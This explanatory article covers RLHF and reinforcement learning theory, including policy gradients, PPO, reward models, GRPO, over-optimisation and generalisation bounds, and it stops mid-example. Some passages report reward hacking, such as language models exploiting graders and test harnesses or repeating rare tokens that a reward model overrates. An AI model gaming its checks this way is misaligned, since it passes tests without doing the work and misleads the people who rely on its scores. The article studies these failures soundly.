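# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: telling robust policies from solutions that work only in training

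## How reinforcement learning, with and without human feedback, learns a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and changing its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, simulated robots and language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the variant for tasks that people find hard to specify but easy to judge, such as answering a question helpfully. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the network's score becomes the reward. OpenAI used RLHF in training ChatGPT, as did Anthropic in training Claude.

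With or without human feedback, training produces a policy, which is a rule for how the program behaves, and a score. A high score can mean that the program has learned the task, or that it has found behaviour that scores well only under the exact conditions of its training. The difference arises from how the program learns.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. The robot's controller is the *agent* (or *actor*), the part of the system that acts. The corridor and the dock make up the *environment*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here just the number of the robot's cell, and the *actions* are left and right. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, for example −1 for every move, plus 10 for reaching the dock, which ends the attempt.

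A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one attempt, and the *return* is the total reward collected over it. If the robot goes right twice, its rewards are −1 and 9 and its return is 8. If it goes left once and then right three times, the two extra moves lower its return to 6. Textbook definitions often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, the direct route has a return of 7.1. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners set γ to 1 for language models, which makes the return the plain total again.

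The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). For the corridor, it could be a short list giving the probability of going right in each cell. Usually the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable weights are together written θ. A *training run* is one execution of the whole training procedure, and its *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices: the starting weights, the order of the data, and which way the robot goes when the policy gives both directions 50%.

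The same terms apply to a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

| Term | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | number of the cell | prompt, plus the answer so far |
| Action | left or right | next token, or the whole answer |
| Trajectory | one attempt to dock | one prompt with its sampled answer |
| Reward | −1 per move, +10 at the dock | one score at the end of the answer |
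| Policy | chance of going right in each cell | probability of each possible next token |

The setup in the right-hand column has very little environment. Prompts come from a fixed dataset, and each action only adds a token to the text. Because the reward arrives once, at the end, many implementations treat the prompt as the state and the entire answer as a single action.

### The policy gradient

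Training aims to make the expected return as large as possible:

J(θ) = E( R(τ) )

Here τ (tau) is a trajectory, R(τ) is its return, and E is the average over all the trajectories that the policy with weights θ could produce, weighted by their probability under that policy. Nobody can enumerate them all, so the algorithm estimates the average by running the policy on a batch of attempts and averaging their returns.

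To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient ∇J, the direction in which to change the weights. There is a snag. Changing θ changes which trajectories occur, so the thing being averaged over moves as well. One identity from calculus, ∇p = p · ∇ log p, gets around this by turning the gradient back into an average over sampled trajectories:

∇J(θ) = E( R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) )

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The sum Σ adds up these changes over all the moves of the attempt, and R(τ) scales them. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's part of the sum drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on θ. The algorithm therefore works from attempts alone, without a model of the corridor.

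Each update then takes a small step, θ ← θ + α · ∇J, where α is the learning rate. The algorithm runs the policy, scores each attempt, and makes the actions in that attempt more likely in proportion to its return, or less likely if the return was negative.

Training never directly adjusts the probability of an action that the policy doesn't sample, however good that action would have been. The data are also *on-policy*, which means that the policy being trained produces them, so its current probabilities determine how likely each action is to appear in the next batch.

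Raw returns make poor weights. The direct route earned 8 and the detour 6, both positive, so the formula makes every action in both attempts more likely, including the wasted first move to the left. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, here the average return of 7, so that the direct route counts +1 and the detour −1. In *Lecture 3* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows why this does not bias the gradient estimate. The probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to 1, so the changes that a constant b would add cancel on average: E(b · ∇ log π) = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0. Strictly, b must not depend on the action it is used to judge, and leaving an attempt's own return out of the average ensures this. The return minus the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better an action does than the policy's expected return in that state.

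A single update can be noisy. Suppose the robot starts at 50% everywhere, with one weight per cell behind a logistic function, and learns from just these two attempts with α = 0.4. All four moves in the detour count as −1, including the step right out of cell 2. That step was correct, but its probability falls from 50% to 47.5% because of the mistake before it. Counting only the rewards that come after each action fixes this. From cell 2 the robot still collected −1 − 1 + 9 = 7, which equals the baseline, so that step contributes nothing to the update, while the probability of going right in cell 3 rises to about 57%. Both versions shift the policy in the right direction on average over many batches, but any single batch can shift it the wrong way. Lambert notes that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse and most attempts score either 0 or 1.

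That is one reason to keep updates small. Another is that the gradient describes the policy that produced the batch, and it goes stale as soon as the weights move. Generating attempts is expensive, though, so algorithms commonly take between one and four steps on each batch before collecting a new one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind much of the early work on RLHF, handles the conflict with a ratio ρ, the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises

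min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and an action that had a probability of 10%. If it turned out well, the push stops once its probability reaches 12%; if it turned out badly, the push stops at 8%. The limit applies only in the direction the update wants to go. Should a good action have slipped to 5% in the meantime, PPO still pushes it back up with full force.

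PPO limits how much the policy can change on each batch, measured from the policy that generated that batch. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so thousands of small changes can take the policy very far from where it began.

### RLHF in three steps

RLHF begins with supervised training. A language model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it on prompts paired with good answers. They compute the error only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, early datasets had around 10,000 human-written examples, and about a million prompts are enough to get a model ready for RLHF. One copy of the trained model becomes the starting policy, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model.

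The second step builds the *reward model*. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit that number to the annotators' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the formula gives the probability that a judge prefers the first:

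P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 82%. Training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the answer the annotator chose and r₂ is the score of the other. If the annotator chose the first answer, the error is 0.20. If the annotator chose the second, the error is 1.70, and training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

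The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. The formula also doesn't account for how strongly an annotator preferred one response. Meta added a margin for strong preferences when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) go further in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, finding it unclear why the model should turn sparse comparisons into rewards. Statisticians made it for players who meet in many matches, whereas annotators compare only a small number of answers, each with few others. This matters because the reward model will later score answers that no annotator saw, and the fitting procedure does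 not guarantee that these extrapolated scores are accurate.

In the third step the policy answers prompts from a dataset, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as PPO updates the policy, over thousands of batches. The objective has a second term:

J(θ) = E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the sampled answer, r the reward model's score and π₀ the frozen reference model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. In practice the software computes log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) for each sampled answer and averages the results. Multiplying this difference by the coefficient β gives the *KL penalty*, which is subtracted from the score. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference to give an answer, the difference is about 3.0, and with β = 0.05, the default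 in one open training library that Lambert describes, the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.15.

Lambert derives in *Lecture 10* that the policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ), where π₀ is the reference policy, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference. If one answer scores 1.5 points above another, the ratio of their probabilities rises by a factor of 4.5 relative to the reference when β = 1, and by exp(30), roughly ten trillion, when β = 0.05. So at the settings people use, the penalty would hardly restrain a policy trained all the way to its optimum, and a good part of the restraint must come from stopping early. The penalty does keep the policy away from text that the reference would practically never write. Without it, a policy can drift into repetitive or degenerate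 answers that happen to score well.

The first team to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training. A controller raised β when the policy's divergence from the reference exceeded a chosen target and lowered it otherwise, so that runs with different seeds ended at the same divergence and could be compared fairly. Modern recipes mostly keep β at a small constant or set it to zero.

### Verifiable rewards and group-relative scoring

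Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from training without a reward model. For mathematics and programming a short program can check the final answer or run a set of tests, and the result, usually 1 or 0, is a *verifiable reward*. The update is the same as before. The favourite algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each the advantage

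Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

so the group supplies the baseline and no extra network has to estimate it. Suppose the group has eight answers. If four are correct, each correct one gets +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.6 and the others −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the prompt teaches nothing. The division by the standard deviation is contentious: a variant called Dr. GRPO removes it because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers agree, while Lambert points out that those prompts may be the hard ones, where a rare success is worth learning from. A rare success may of course also be a guess. The checker pays the same for a right number at the end of bad reasoning.

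Many of these recipes drop the KL penalty, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models on Lambert's list of 2026 recipes. When he and his colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. He argues that a verifiable reward is ground truth, so there is less for the policy to exploit. That seems right for the final number in a maths problem. The argument is weaker for software, where code can pass the tests without solving the task. Lambert himself describes models in *Lecture 9* that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of doing the work.

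### Robust policies and fortuitous solutions

A *robust policy* keeps doing the intended task when conditions differ from training within a stated range. A robot that finds the dock in any of the five cells is robust to the dock's position, but this doesn't show that it can handle stairs. A *fortuitous solution* scores well in training because of something particular to that run, environment or reward, and fails when that changes.

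A task usually has many policies that earn about the same reward. Lambert quotes a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that on-policy training tends towards the ones closest to the starting model. This helps if the starting model was sound, but a policy can be close to the starting model without doing the task for the right reason. The corridor example shows three ways this can go wrong.

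Success can depend on the random seed. Suppose cell 1 holds a lesser prize worth 4 points. A robot whose first few attempts happen to go left finds this prize, becomes more likely to go left, and may settle there with a return of 2. With another seed, the robot goes right early on and learns to collect 8. Someone who trained once and got the second result would credit the recipe with a success that was partly luck. The policy may keep working perfectly well, but another run of the same recipe may fail, and how often that happens in practice has to be measured.

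A policy's success can also depend on the training environment. If we remove the prize again and leave the dock in cell 5 throughout training, "always go right" earns the maximum reward. If we then move the dock to cell 1, the robot drives into the far wall. Repeating the training with new seeds would not have exposed this problem, because nearly every seed produces the same policy. Exposing it requires a *held-out environment*, a version of the task not used in training.

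Success can also rest on an error in the reward. Suppose the sensor that reports docking also fires when the robot's wheels cross a seam in the floor of cell 4, without ending the attempt. A robot that moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 then collects 10 points every second move and never charges. Training with new seeds leads to the same behavior, and changing the starting position doesn't expose the error as long as the same sensor determines the score. Detecting it requires a separate measurement, such as the battery's charge. Language models can exploit reward errors too. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model's training gives those tokens high scores.

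A policy can have all of these faults at once, or pass one test and fail another. A report that a policy is robust is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the testers changed.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

The faulty sensor and the fixed dock are different kinds of failure, but the usual word for failure outside training, overfitting, is applied to both. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the distinction in its chapter on over-optimisation. In *overfitting*, a model memorises its training examples, so its accuracy rises on them and falls on held-out examples of the same task. In *over-optimisation*, the policy gets better at what the reward measures, even on new prompts, but the reward stops tracking what people wanted; in Lambert's words, "the metric itself was never quite right". Quality by any independent measure rises at first, then peaks and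 declines while the reward keeps climbing. Lambert's typical case is a long, confident answer that scores well but is no more helpful than a short one would be.

Testing on held-out prompts, the standard defence against overfitting, can miss over-optimisation completely if the reward model used in training also scores the test responses. Detecting it requires a second source of scores, either fresh human ratings or a reward model with different errors.

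Lambert does not fully separate the terms. His chapter on regularisation defines "over-optimisation" more loosely, as any case where a model learns too much from a reward and performs worse outside the training distribution. That definition would also cover the robot that always goes right. The narrow sense is better for diagnosis because it indicates which test to run.

Even in the narrow sense, the two failures are connected. Following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, Lambert lists three sources of error in RLHF: the reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted the comparisons it learned from, and the policy may train too hard against it. The second is ordinary overfitting, but in the reward model rather than the policy. If the reward model has memorised accidental features of a few thousand comparisons, it rewards those features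 and the policy optimises for them. Lambert concludes that RLHF can never fully escape over-optimisation, because its reward is always a learned estimate. The harm still depends on how strongly a given run optimises that reward and how wrong the estimate is for the outputs the policy comes to produce, and the training reward does not measure either.

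## Theory: why success in training cannot show that a policy is robust

A training score measures how a policy behaved in the situations that came up during training. Two policies that behave alike in those situations get the same score, however differently they behave elsewhere, so the score cannot be used to choose between them. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

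### Two policies for one maze

A robot is in a maze whose walls never move, with the exit 20 moves from the start. One policy replays a memorised list of 20 moves and ignores where the robot is. Another looks at the walls and the exit and picks the move that shortens the route. Both reach the exit on every attempt, so both score 100%. They also produce the same trajectory, so no other statistic from the training attempts could distinguish them either.

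If the floor is wet, each move has a 10% chance of failing because the wheels spin and the robot stays where it is. After one failure, the list is a step ahead of the robot, and its other 19 moves can't cover a distance of 20. The list therefore works only if no move fails, which has probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The steering policy repeats any move that fails and gets out in about 22 moves on average.

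A robot can pass the wet-floor test without steering by sight. A third policy could store the right move for every cell of this particular maze, so that it recovers from a slip but fails once somebody moves a wall.

Real training favors robust policies a little more than this example does, because policies sample their actions at random, especially early on. A stray move, much like a slip, puts the robot somewhere the list does not cover, and the list gets less reward there. But training makes successful actions more probable, so stray moves become rare as the score rises, and late in training the robot may hardly leave its usual route.

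### When training prefers the worse policy

In the maze, the memorising policy and the sound one score equally in training. In other tasks the memorising policy scores higher. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) proves this for agents that train on a fixed set of game levels. It treats each training level as an *instance*, a level whose random events follow a fixed script, so the same sequence of actions always brings the same result.

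Their simplest example amounts to a row of slot machines. Suppose there are five, one of which pays out on 60% of plays and the rest on 50%. The robust policy always plays the 60% machine and wins about 60 times in 100. But if training replays a single instance, every outcome is fixed in advance, and the probability that at least one machine pays out on any given play is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5⁴ = 97.5%. A policy that memorises which machine to choose on each play therefore wins 97 or 98 times in 100 in training, but only about 50 to 60 times in 100 on a new instance.

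Maximising return on a fixed set of levels thus favours any policy that can recognise the level and replay what worked there. Bertran and colleagues call such policies speed-running, after players who race through games they have memorised. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin worth 10 points at the end of each level, a speed-running agent takes a running jump because that level happens to have nothing dangerous at the landing spot. Their baseline agent trained on 500 levels and averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 and 9.05 on new ones. Choosing between them by their scores on the 500 levels would therefore have selected the agent that did worse on new levels.

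### The epistemic POMDP

A task is a Markov decision process (MDP) when the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. When something relevant stays hidden, as an opponent's cards do in poker, the task is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that having too few training environments turns an MDP into a POMDP. They call the result an *epistemic POMDP* because only the agent's lack of knowledge hides the relevant information.

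The main example from Ghosh and colleagues is a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a garment and names its category. A right answer ends the attempt with a reward of 0. After a wrong answer, the agent receives a reward of −1 and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. On a new picture, the agent either got the answer at once or repeated one wrong answer until the attempt ended. The picture doesn't change after a wrong guess, so a policy that maps pictures to labels gives the same label again.

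The harm this does is easy to calculate. Suppose that, based on the training pictures, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a coat, a 30% chance of being a pullover and a 10% chance of being a shirt.

| Policy | Score on training pictures | Expected score on the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the likeliest label | 0 | −8 |
| Guess at random, with the best fixed probabilities | 0 | about −1.7 |
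| Try the labels in order of likelihood | 0 | −0.5 |

The first policy loses all 20 points in the 40% of cases where the garment isn't a coat. The second chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood, here about 47%, 33% and 19%, which is the best a policy without memory can do. On training pictures the label is never in doubt, so all three policies answer correctly immediately and get the same score.

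The general construction goes as follows.

1. Before training, many environments are possible. In the guessing game, an environment is a complete rule that gives every picture a label.
2. Training data D rule out the environments that contradict them. The ones that survive agree on the training pictures but may disagree about others. Bayes' rule gives each surviving environment M a probability P(M | D).
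3. In testing, the agent faces one of these environments for the whole attempt. It sees the state but not which environment it is in.
4. The agent's expected return in testing is therefore its average return over the surviving environments, J(π) = E( J_M(π) ), with M weighted by P(M | D).

The last step is exact if the true environment comes from the distribution that the analyst assumed at the start. The best policy for new conditions is then the best policy for the POMDP. That policy usually needs memory, because the result of each action gives information about which environment the agent is in. Standard training instead treats the training environments as fully observable. Some deterministic policy without memory is always among the best for such a task, so the training objective gives no advantage to policies that are random or use memory.

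In a blog post also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) applies the same reasoning to mazes that the agent sees from above. If the policy picks a wrong move at a junction and the agent walks into a wall, the view stays the same, so the policy picks the same move again and the agent stays stuck. Repeating a failed move, which saved the steering robot on the wet floor, helps when the move failed by chance but ruins the attempt when the policy is wrong about the maze. A policy that reacts only to the current view cannot tell these cases apart.

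A policy that is optimal in nearly all the surviving environments can still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of them and loses 200 in the rest. Always taking it loses about a point per step on average, while a policy that acts at random loses half as much. Ghosh and colleagues also construct a case in which the action with the best average reward is not optimal in any environment. One option earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing in either. If both environments are equally likely, waiting is best on average, although an agent that could identify its environment would never wait.

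Rewarding varied actions, a common practice, does not help either, because it makes the policy more random everywhere. Randomness helps where the agent is uncertain but hurts elsewhere. For example, suppose an agent faces ten forks in a row, with the goal at either the far left or the far right. A policy that picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it succeeds half the time. If it also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of the nine later forks, its success rate drops to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%.

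The problem disappears if one policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the training data. The agent then does not need to work out which environment it is in, and ordinary training can find the right policy.

Calculating P(M | D) is infeasible for a game played from images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble called LEEP. They draw four overlapping samples of the training levels and train a policy on each with PPO. To combine the policies, they take the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, and rescale these so that they sum to 1. During training, each policy is also penalized for differing from the combined policy. If all four policies give "left" 95% at a junction, the combined policy does too. If two give "left" 90% and two give "right" 90%, the combined policy goes each way half the time. It therefore acts more randomly where the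 training levels allowed the policies to disagree.

The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically, with 200 training levels and five seeds. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish, with less variation between seeds. The blog post counts all four as wins, which overstates the BigFish result. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided the decline. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. These results are decent support for the diagnosis, though the researchers chose games with a known gap between training and test scores, and four policies are a crude approximation of all the environments that the data allow.

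### What a number of training levels can guarantee

More training levels make memorising harder, and Bertran and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. Write V_train for a policy's expected return on its training instances and V_test for its expected return over the whole population of instances. Then

| E( V_train − V_test ) | ≤ √( (2C² / n) · I )

where n is the number of training instances, and expected returns lie between −C/2 and C/2. I is the *mutual information* between the training set and the learned policy, roughly how much the policy reveals about which levels it trained on. E averages over repeated draws of the training set.

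Suppose returns lie between −5 and 5, so that C = 10, and there are 500 levels. If I is 10 nats (about 14 bits), the average gap is at most 2 points. With 2,000 levels and the same I, it is at most 1. But if the policy stores one nat about every level, then with 500 levels I is 500 and the limit is 14 points, which is wider than the whole range of returns. Adding levels doesn't lower this limit, because I grows as fast as n.

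The paper puts the absolute value inside the average, which cannot be right in general. A policy fixed before any levels are drawn has I = 0, which makes the bound zero, yet on almost any finite set it will score slightly above or below its true average. The proof relies on a theorem by Xu and Raginsky that limits the average gap, as in the formula above.

The guarantee assumes that training levels are independent draws from the same population as the test levels, and that returns are bounded. It applies to the average over many training sets, so it may not hold for the one a developer actually used. Using it also requires a value for I, which can't be determined from the training return, because a speed-running policy and a careful one can both average 9.5 in training while I is large for one and small for the other.

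### When the reward is learned

RLHF has little environment to vary, and the uncertainty is instead about the reward. Many reward functions fit the annotators' comparisons about equally well but disagree about answers that annotators seldom or never saw. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that even when a learned reward has low error on a large set of comparisons, a policy trained on it can lose a substantial amount of true reward.

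They assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, with true weights θ*. The reward model estimates these weights by the usual fitting procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ K · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where θ̂ is the estimate, n the number of comparisons and K a constant. So the error shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The catch is in how the left-hand side measures error. It weights each kind of difference between answers by how often that difference occurs in the data, so a large mistake about a rare kind of answer barely counts.

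A *greedy* policy, which always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward, can pick such a mistake. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that for some problems its expected reward is at least 0.1 below the best policy's for every sample size n above 1, so more data of the same kind never closes the gap.

An example with three answers shows how the two results fit together. Suppose answer A is worth 1 point and answers B and C are worth 0. Annotators compare A with B ten thousand times, and A with C once. By the Bradley-Terry formula, C wins that single comparison with probability 27%. If it does, the fitting procedure pushes C's score as high as the model's limits allow, and the greedy policy answers C every time, scoring 1 point less than if it answered A. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27 points, and another million comparisons of A with B would not change that. The reward model still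 appears very accurate, because overrating C by 5 points adds only about 5/√10,000 = 0.05 to the weighted error. Held-out comparisons drawn in the same proportions would hardly reveal the problem either.

The paper's remedy is *pessimism*, which subtracts a margin from each estimated reward, with a larger margin where there are fewer supporting data. A then scores higher than C, which has only one comparison behind it. Under the paper's coverage condition, the loss shrinks at the same rate as the error above. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why this works. A pessimistic choice only needs data that cover a good option, whereas a greedy choice needs data that cover every option, since any poorly sampled one may look best by luck. Pessimism can't make up for missing data, however. The loss bounds in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) depend on coefficients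 that measure how well the data cover the relevant answers, and they guarantee nothing when those coefficients are infinite.

These worst-case results apply to a linear reward and a policy that maximises it without regularisation. In practice, reward models are neural networks, and developers stop training early or penalise departures from the reference model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest that such regularisation can act as a form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near familiar answers. That seems plausible for the KL penalty, but the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not how many comparisons support an answer. Disagreement between separately trained reward models gives a more direct estimate of the margin, but it does not reveal errors that the models share.

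### The reply: learners do not choose at random

Underdetermination means that a bad policy could have earned the same score, but not that training is likely to find one. A learning algorithm starts from particular weights and reaches some high-scoring policies far more readily than others. On-policy training, for example, tends to stay close to the starting model.

With varied training data, many shortcuts also take more bits to store. A list of 20 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 40 bits. Lists for a thousand different mazes take 40,000 bits, plus whatever is needed to recognise each maze, while a rule for steering by sight stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions, or the policy can't store that many lists, training should produce the rule.

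Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this intuition into a guarantee for language models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

Here m is the number of training prompts, k the number of sampled answers per prompt, and b the number of bits needed to write down how training changed the model. For the 456,285 mathematics questions, with k = 64 and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts about 7 percentage points from the accuracy if the change fits in 5,000 bits. Ordinary fine-tuning might adjust ten million numbers of 16 bits each. The formula would then subtract more than 12 from an accuracy that cannot exceed 1, so it would give no guarantee.

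To reduce b, Zhu, Alur and Kang first trained a 4-billion-parameter model normally. They then trained a second copy, with very few adjustable numbers, to imitate it, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the originals' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the untrained base model and within 6–11% of the compressed model's actual accuracy. Success in training can therefore support a claim about new prompts when the training set is large and varied and the change to the model is demonstrably simple. The maze lists would get no such guarantee, because they need 40 more bits for every new maze, which keeps their penalty near 3.7 however many mazes there are.

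A preference for simple policies helps only if the intended policy is the simplest one that fits the training data. In the five-cell corridor with the charging dock always in cell 5, "always go right" is shorter than any rule for finding the dock. Adding ten thousand corridors that differ only in their wallpaper wouldn't change that, because going right still reaches the dock in all of them. To rule out the shortcut, the training set has to contain cases where the shortcut and the intended policy choose different actions, and someone has to think of those cases or generate them by luck.

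A training set may have to contain a great many environments before success on it shows that a policy generalises. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (2021) constructs a family of tasks in which a substantial error can remain after training on 2ᵀ environments, where T is the number of steps in the task. At 30 steps, that is over a billion environments. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) finds a similar exponential cost in its hard cases, and obtains its positive result only for environments that meet a closeness condition. These cases were designed to be difficult, and real mazes or maths problems have far more in common with one another. That shared structure makes generalisation possible, but relying on a larger training set means assuming that the task has it.

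Test conditions also have to resemble training conditions. Zhu, Alur and Kang state that their guarantee fails when the mix of prompts changes in deployment. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for agents that act on images. Its bound on the gap is small only if the agent represents training and test scenes similarly. The reward also has to be right, because all these guarantees cover only the score that the checker or reward model gives.

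Where the reply succeeds, it relies on facts about the training set, the algorithm and the reward that the return doesn't contain. Testing the finished policy requires fewer assumptions. Zhu, Alur and Kang note that if developers have a labelled sample from the target conditions and don't use it to choose the policy, the simplicity term drops out and only sampling error remains. With 1,000 independent tasks scored as right or wrong, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is no more than about 4 percentage points below the measured one, regardless of what the policy learned or how.

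## Theory and small experiments: how a learner that makes its own data amplifies noise

In supervised learning, the dataset doesn't change as the model trains. If a batch of odd photographs leads an image classifier to mistake cats for dogs, the next batch still contains correctly labelled cats, which correct the error. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data. If it drifts towards the lesser prize in the corridor, it makes fewer attempts that reach the dock, so the next batch contains less evidence of its mistake.

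*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) works out how this affects the speed of learning in a simple case. The learner sees a situation and has to pick the one action that gives a reward of 1, while all others give 0. Let J be the probability that it picks correctly. If a teacher supplies the right answer every time, the average update is proportional to 1 − J, so a bad learner improves quickly. If the learner has to find the right answer by trying actions, the average update is proportional to J(1 − J), because it gets no reward from an action it doesn't try. At J = 1% these factors are 0.99 and 0.0099, so the learner that makes its own data improves a hundred times more slowly.

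### How much information a batch contains

A batch of attempts usually holds much less information than its number of steps suggests, because steps in the same trajectory resemble one another. A robot that takes a wrong turn early spends the rest of the attempt in the wrong part of the building. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview whole households, since ten people at one address reveal less about a country than ten people at ten addresses. For n steps in trajectories of m steps each, the *effective sample size* is

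n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two steps of the same trajectory, and different trajectories are independent. Suppose a robot collects 1,600 steps in 16 trajectories of 100, and ρ is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so an average over the batch, such as the mean reward per step, is about as precise as an average over 32 independent steps. Its margin of error is seven times wider than the raw count would suggest.

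Longer trajectories barely help, because as m grows, the value of one trajectory approaches that of 1/ρ independent steps, which is 2 here. More trajectories do help. The same 1,600 steps split into 160 trajectories of 10 would be worth about 291 independent steps. In most real tasks the correlation fades as steps get further apart, so a formula with a single ρ is only a rough guide.

A language model usually gets one score per answer as its reward, even when the answer is a thousand tokens long. Answers to the same prompt also tend to be right or wrong together, because some prompts are harder than others. If the model answers 64 prompts eight times each, and scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 512 scores estimate its average accuracy about as well as 165 independent scores would.

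How much noise a learner can tolerate depends on the size of the gradient it is estimating. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) study the variance of a one-trajectory gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging over N independent trajectories divides this ratio by N, so if the ratio is 500, the learner needs 500 trajectories to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Han and Yang calculated the ratio exactly for simple control problems and found that it typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum.

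The best policy in Han and Yang's linear problems has no randomness, and the variance of the gradient estimate grows as the policy becomes less random. In the one-step version, when starting positions vary much more than the policy's actions do, halving the spread of the actions roughly quadruples the ratio. Training with exact gradients could bring the policy close to the optimum, but training with sampled gradients often failed to converge. Han and Yang used the plain policy gradient without a baseline, so the numbers don't carry over to PPO. Still, a batch that is large enough early in training may be too small later.

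Correlated examples make updates noisy in supervised learning too, for instance when a batch consists of neighbouring frames from one video. In reinforcement learning, a noisy update also changes the next batch.

### Drift between equally good actions

A *softmax* policy chooses between actions A and B, which both always give a reward of 1. Each action has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Both scores start at 0, so each action starts with a probability of 0.50. The step size is 0.5 and there is no baseline.

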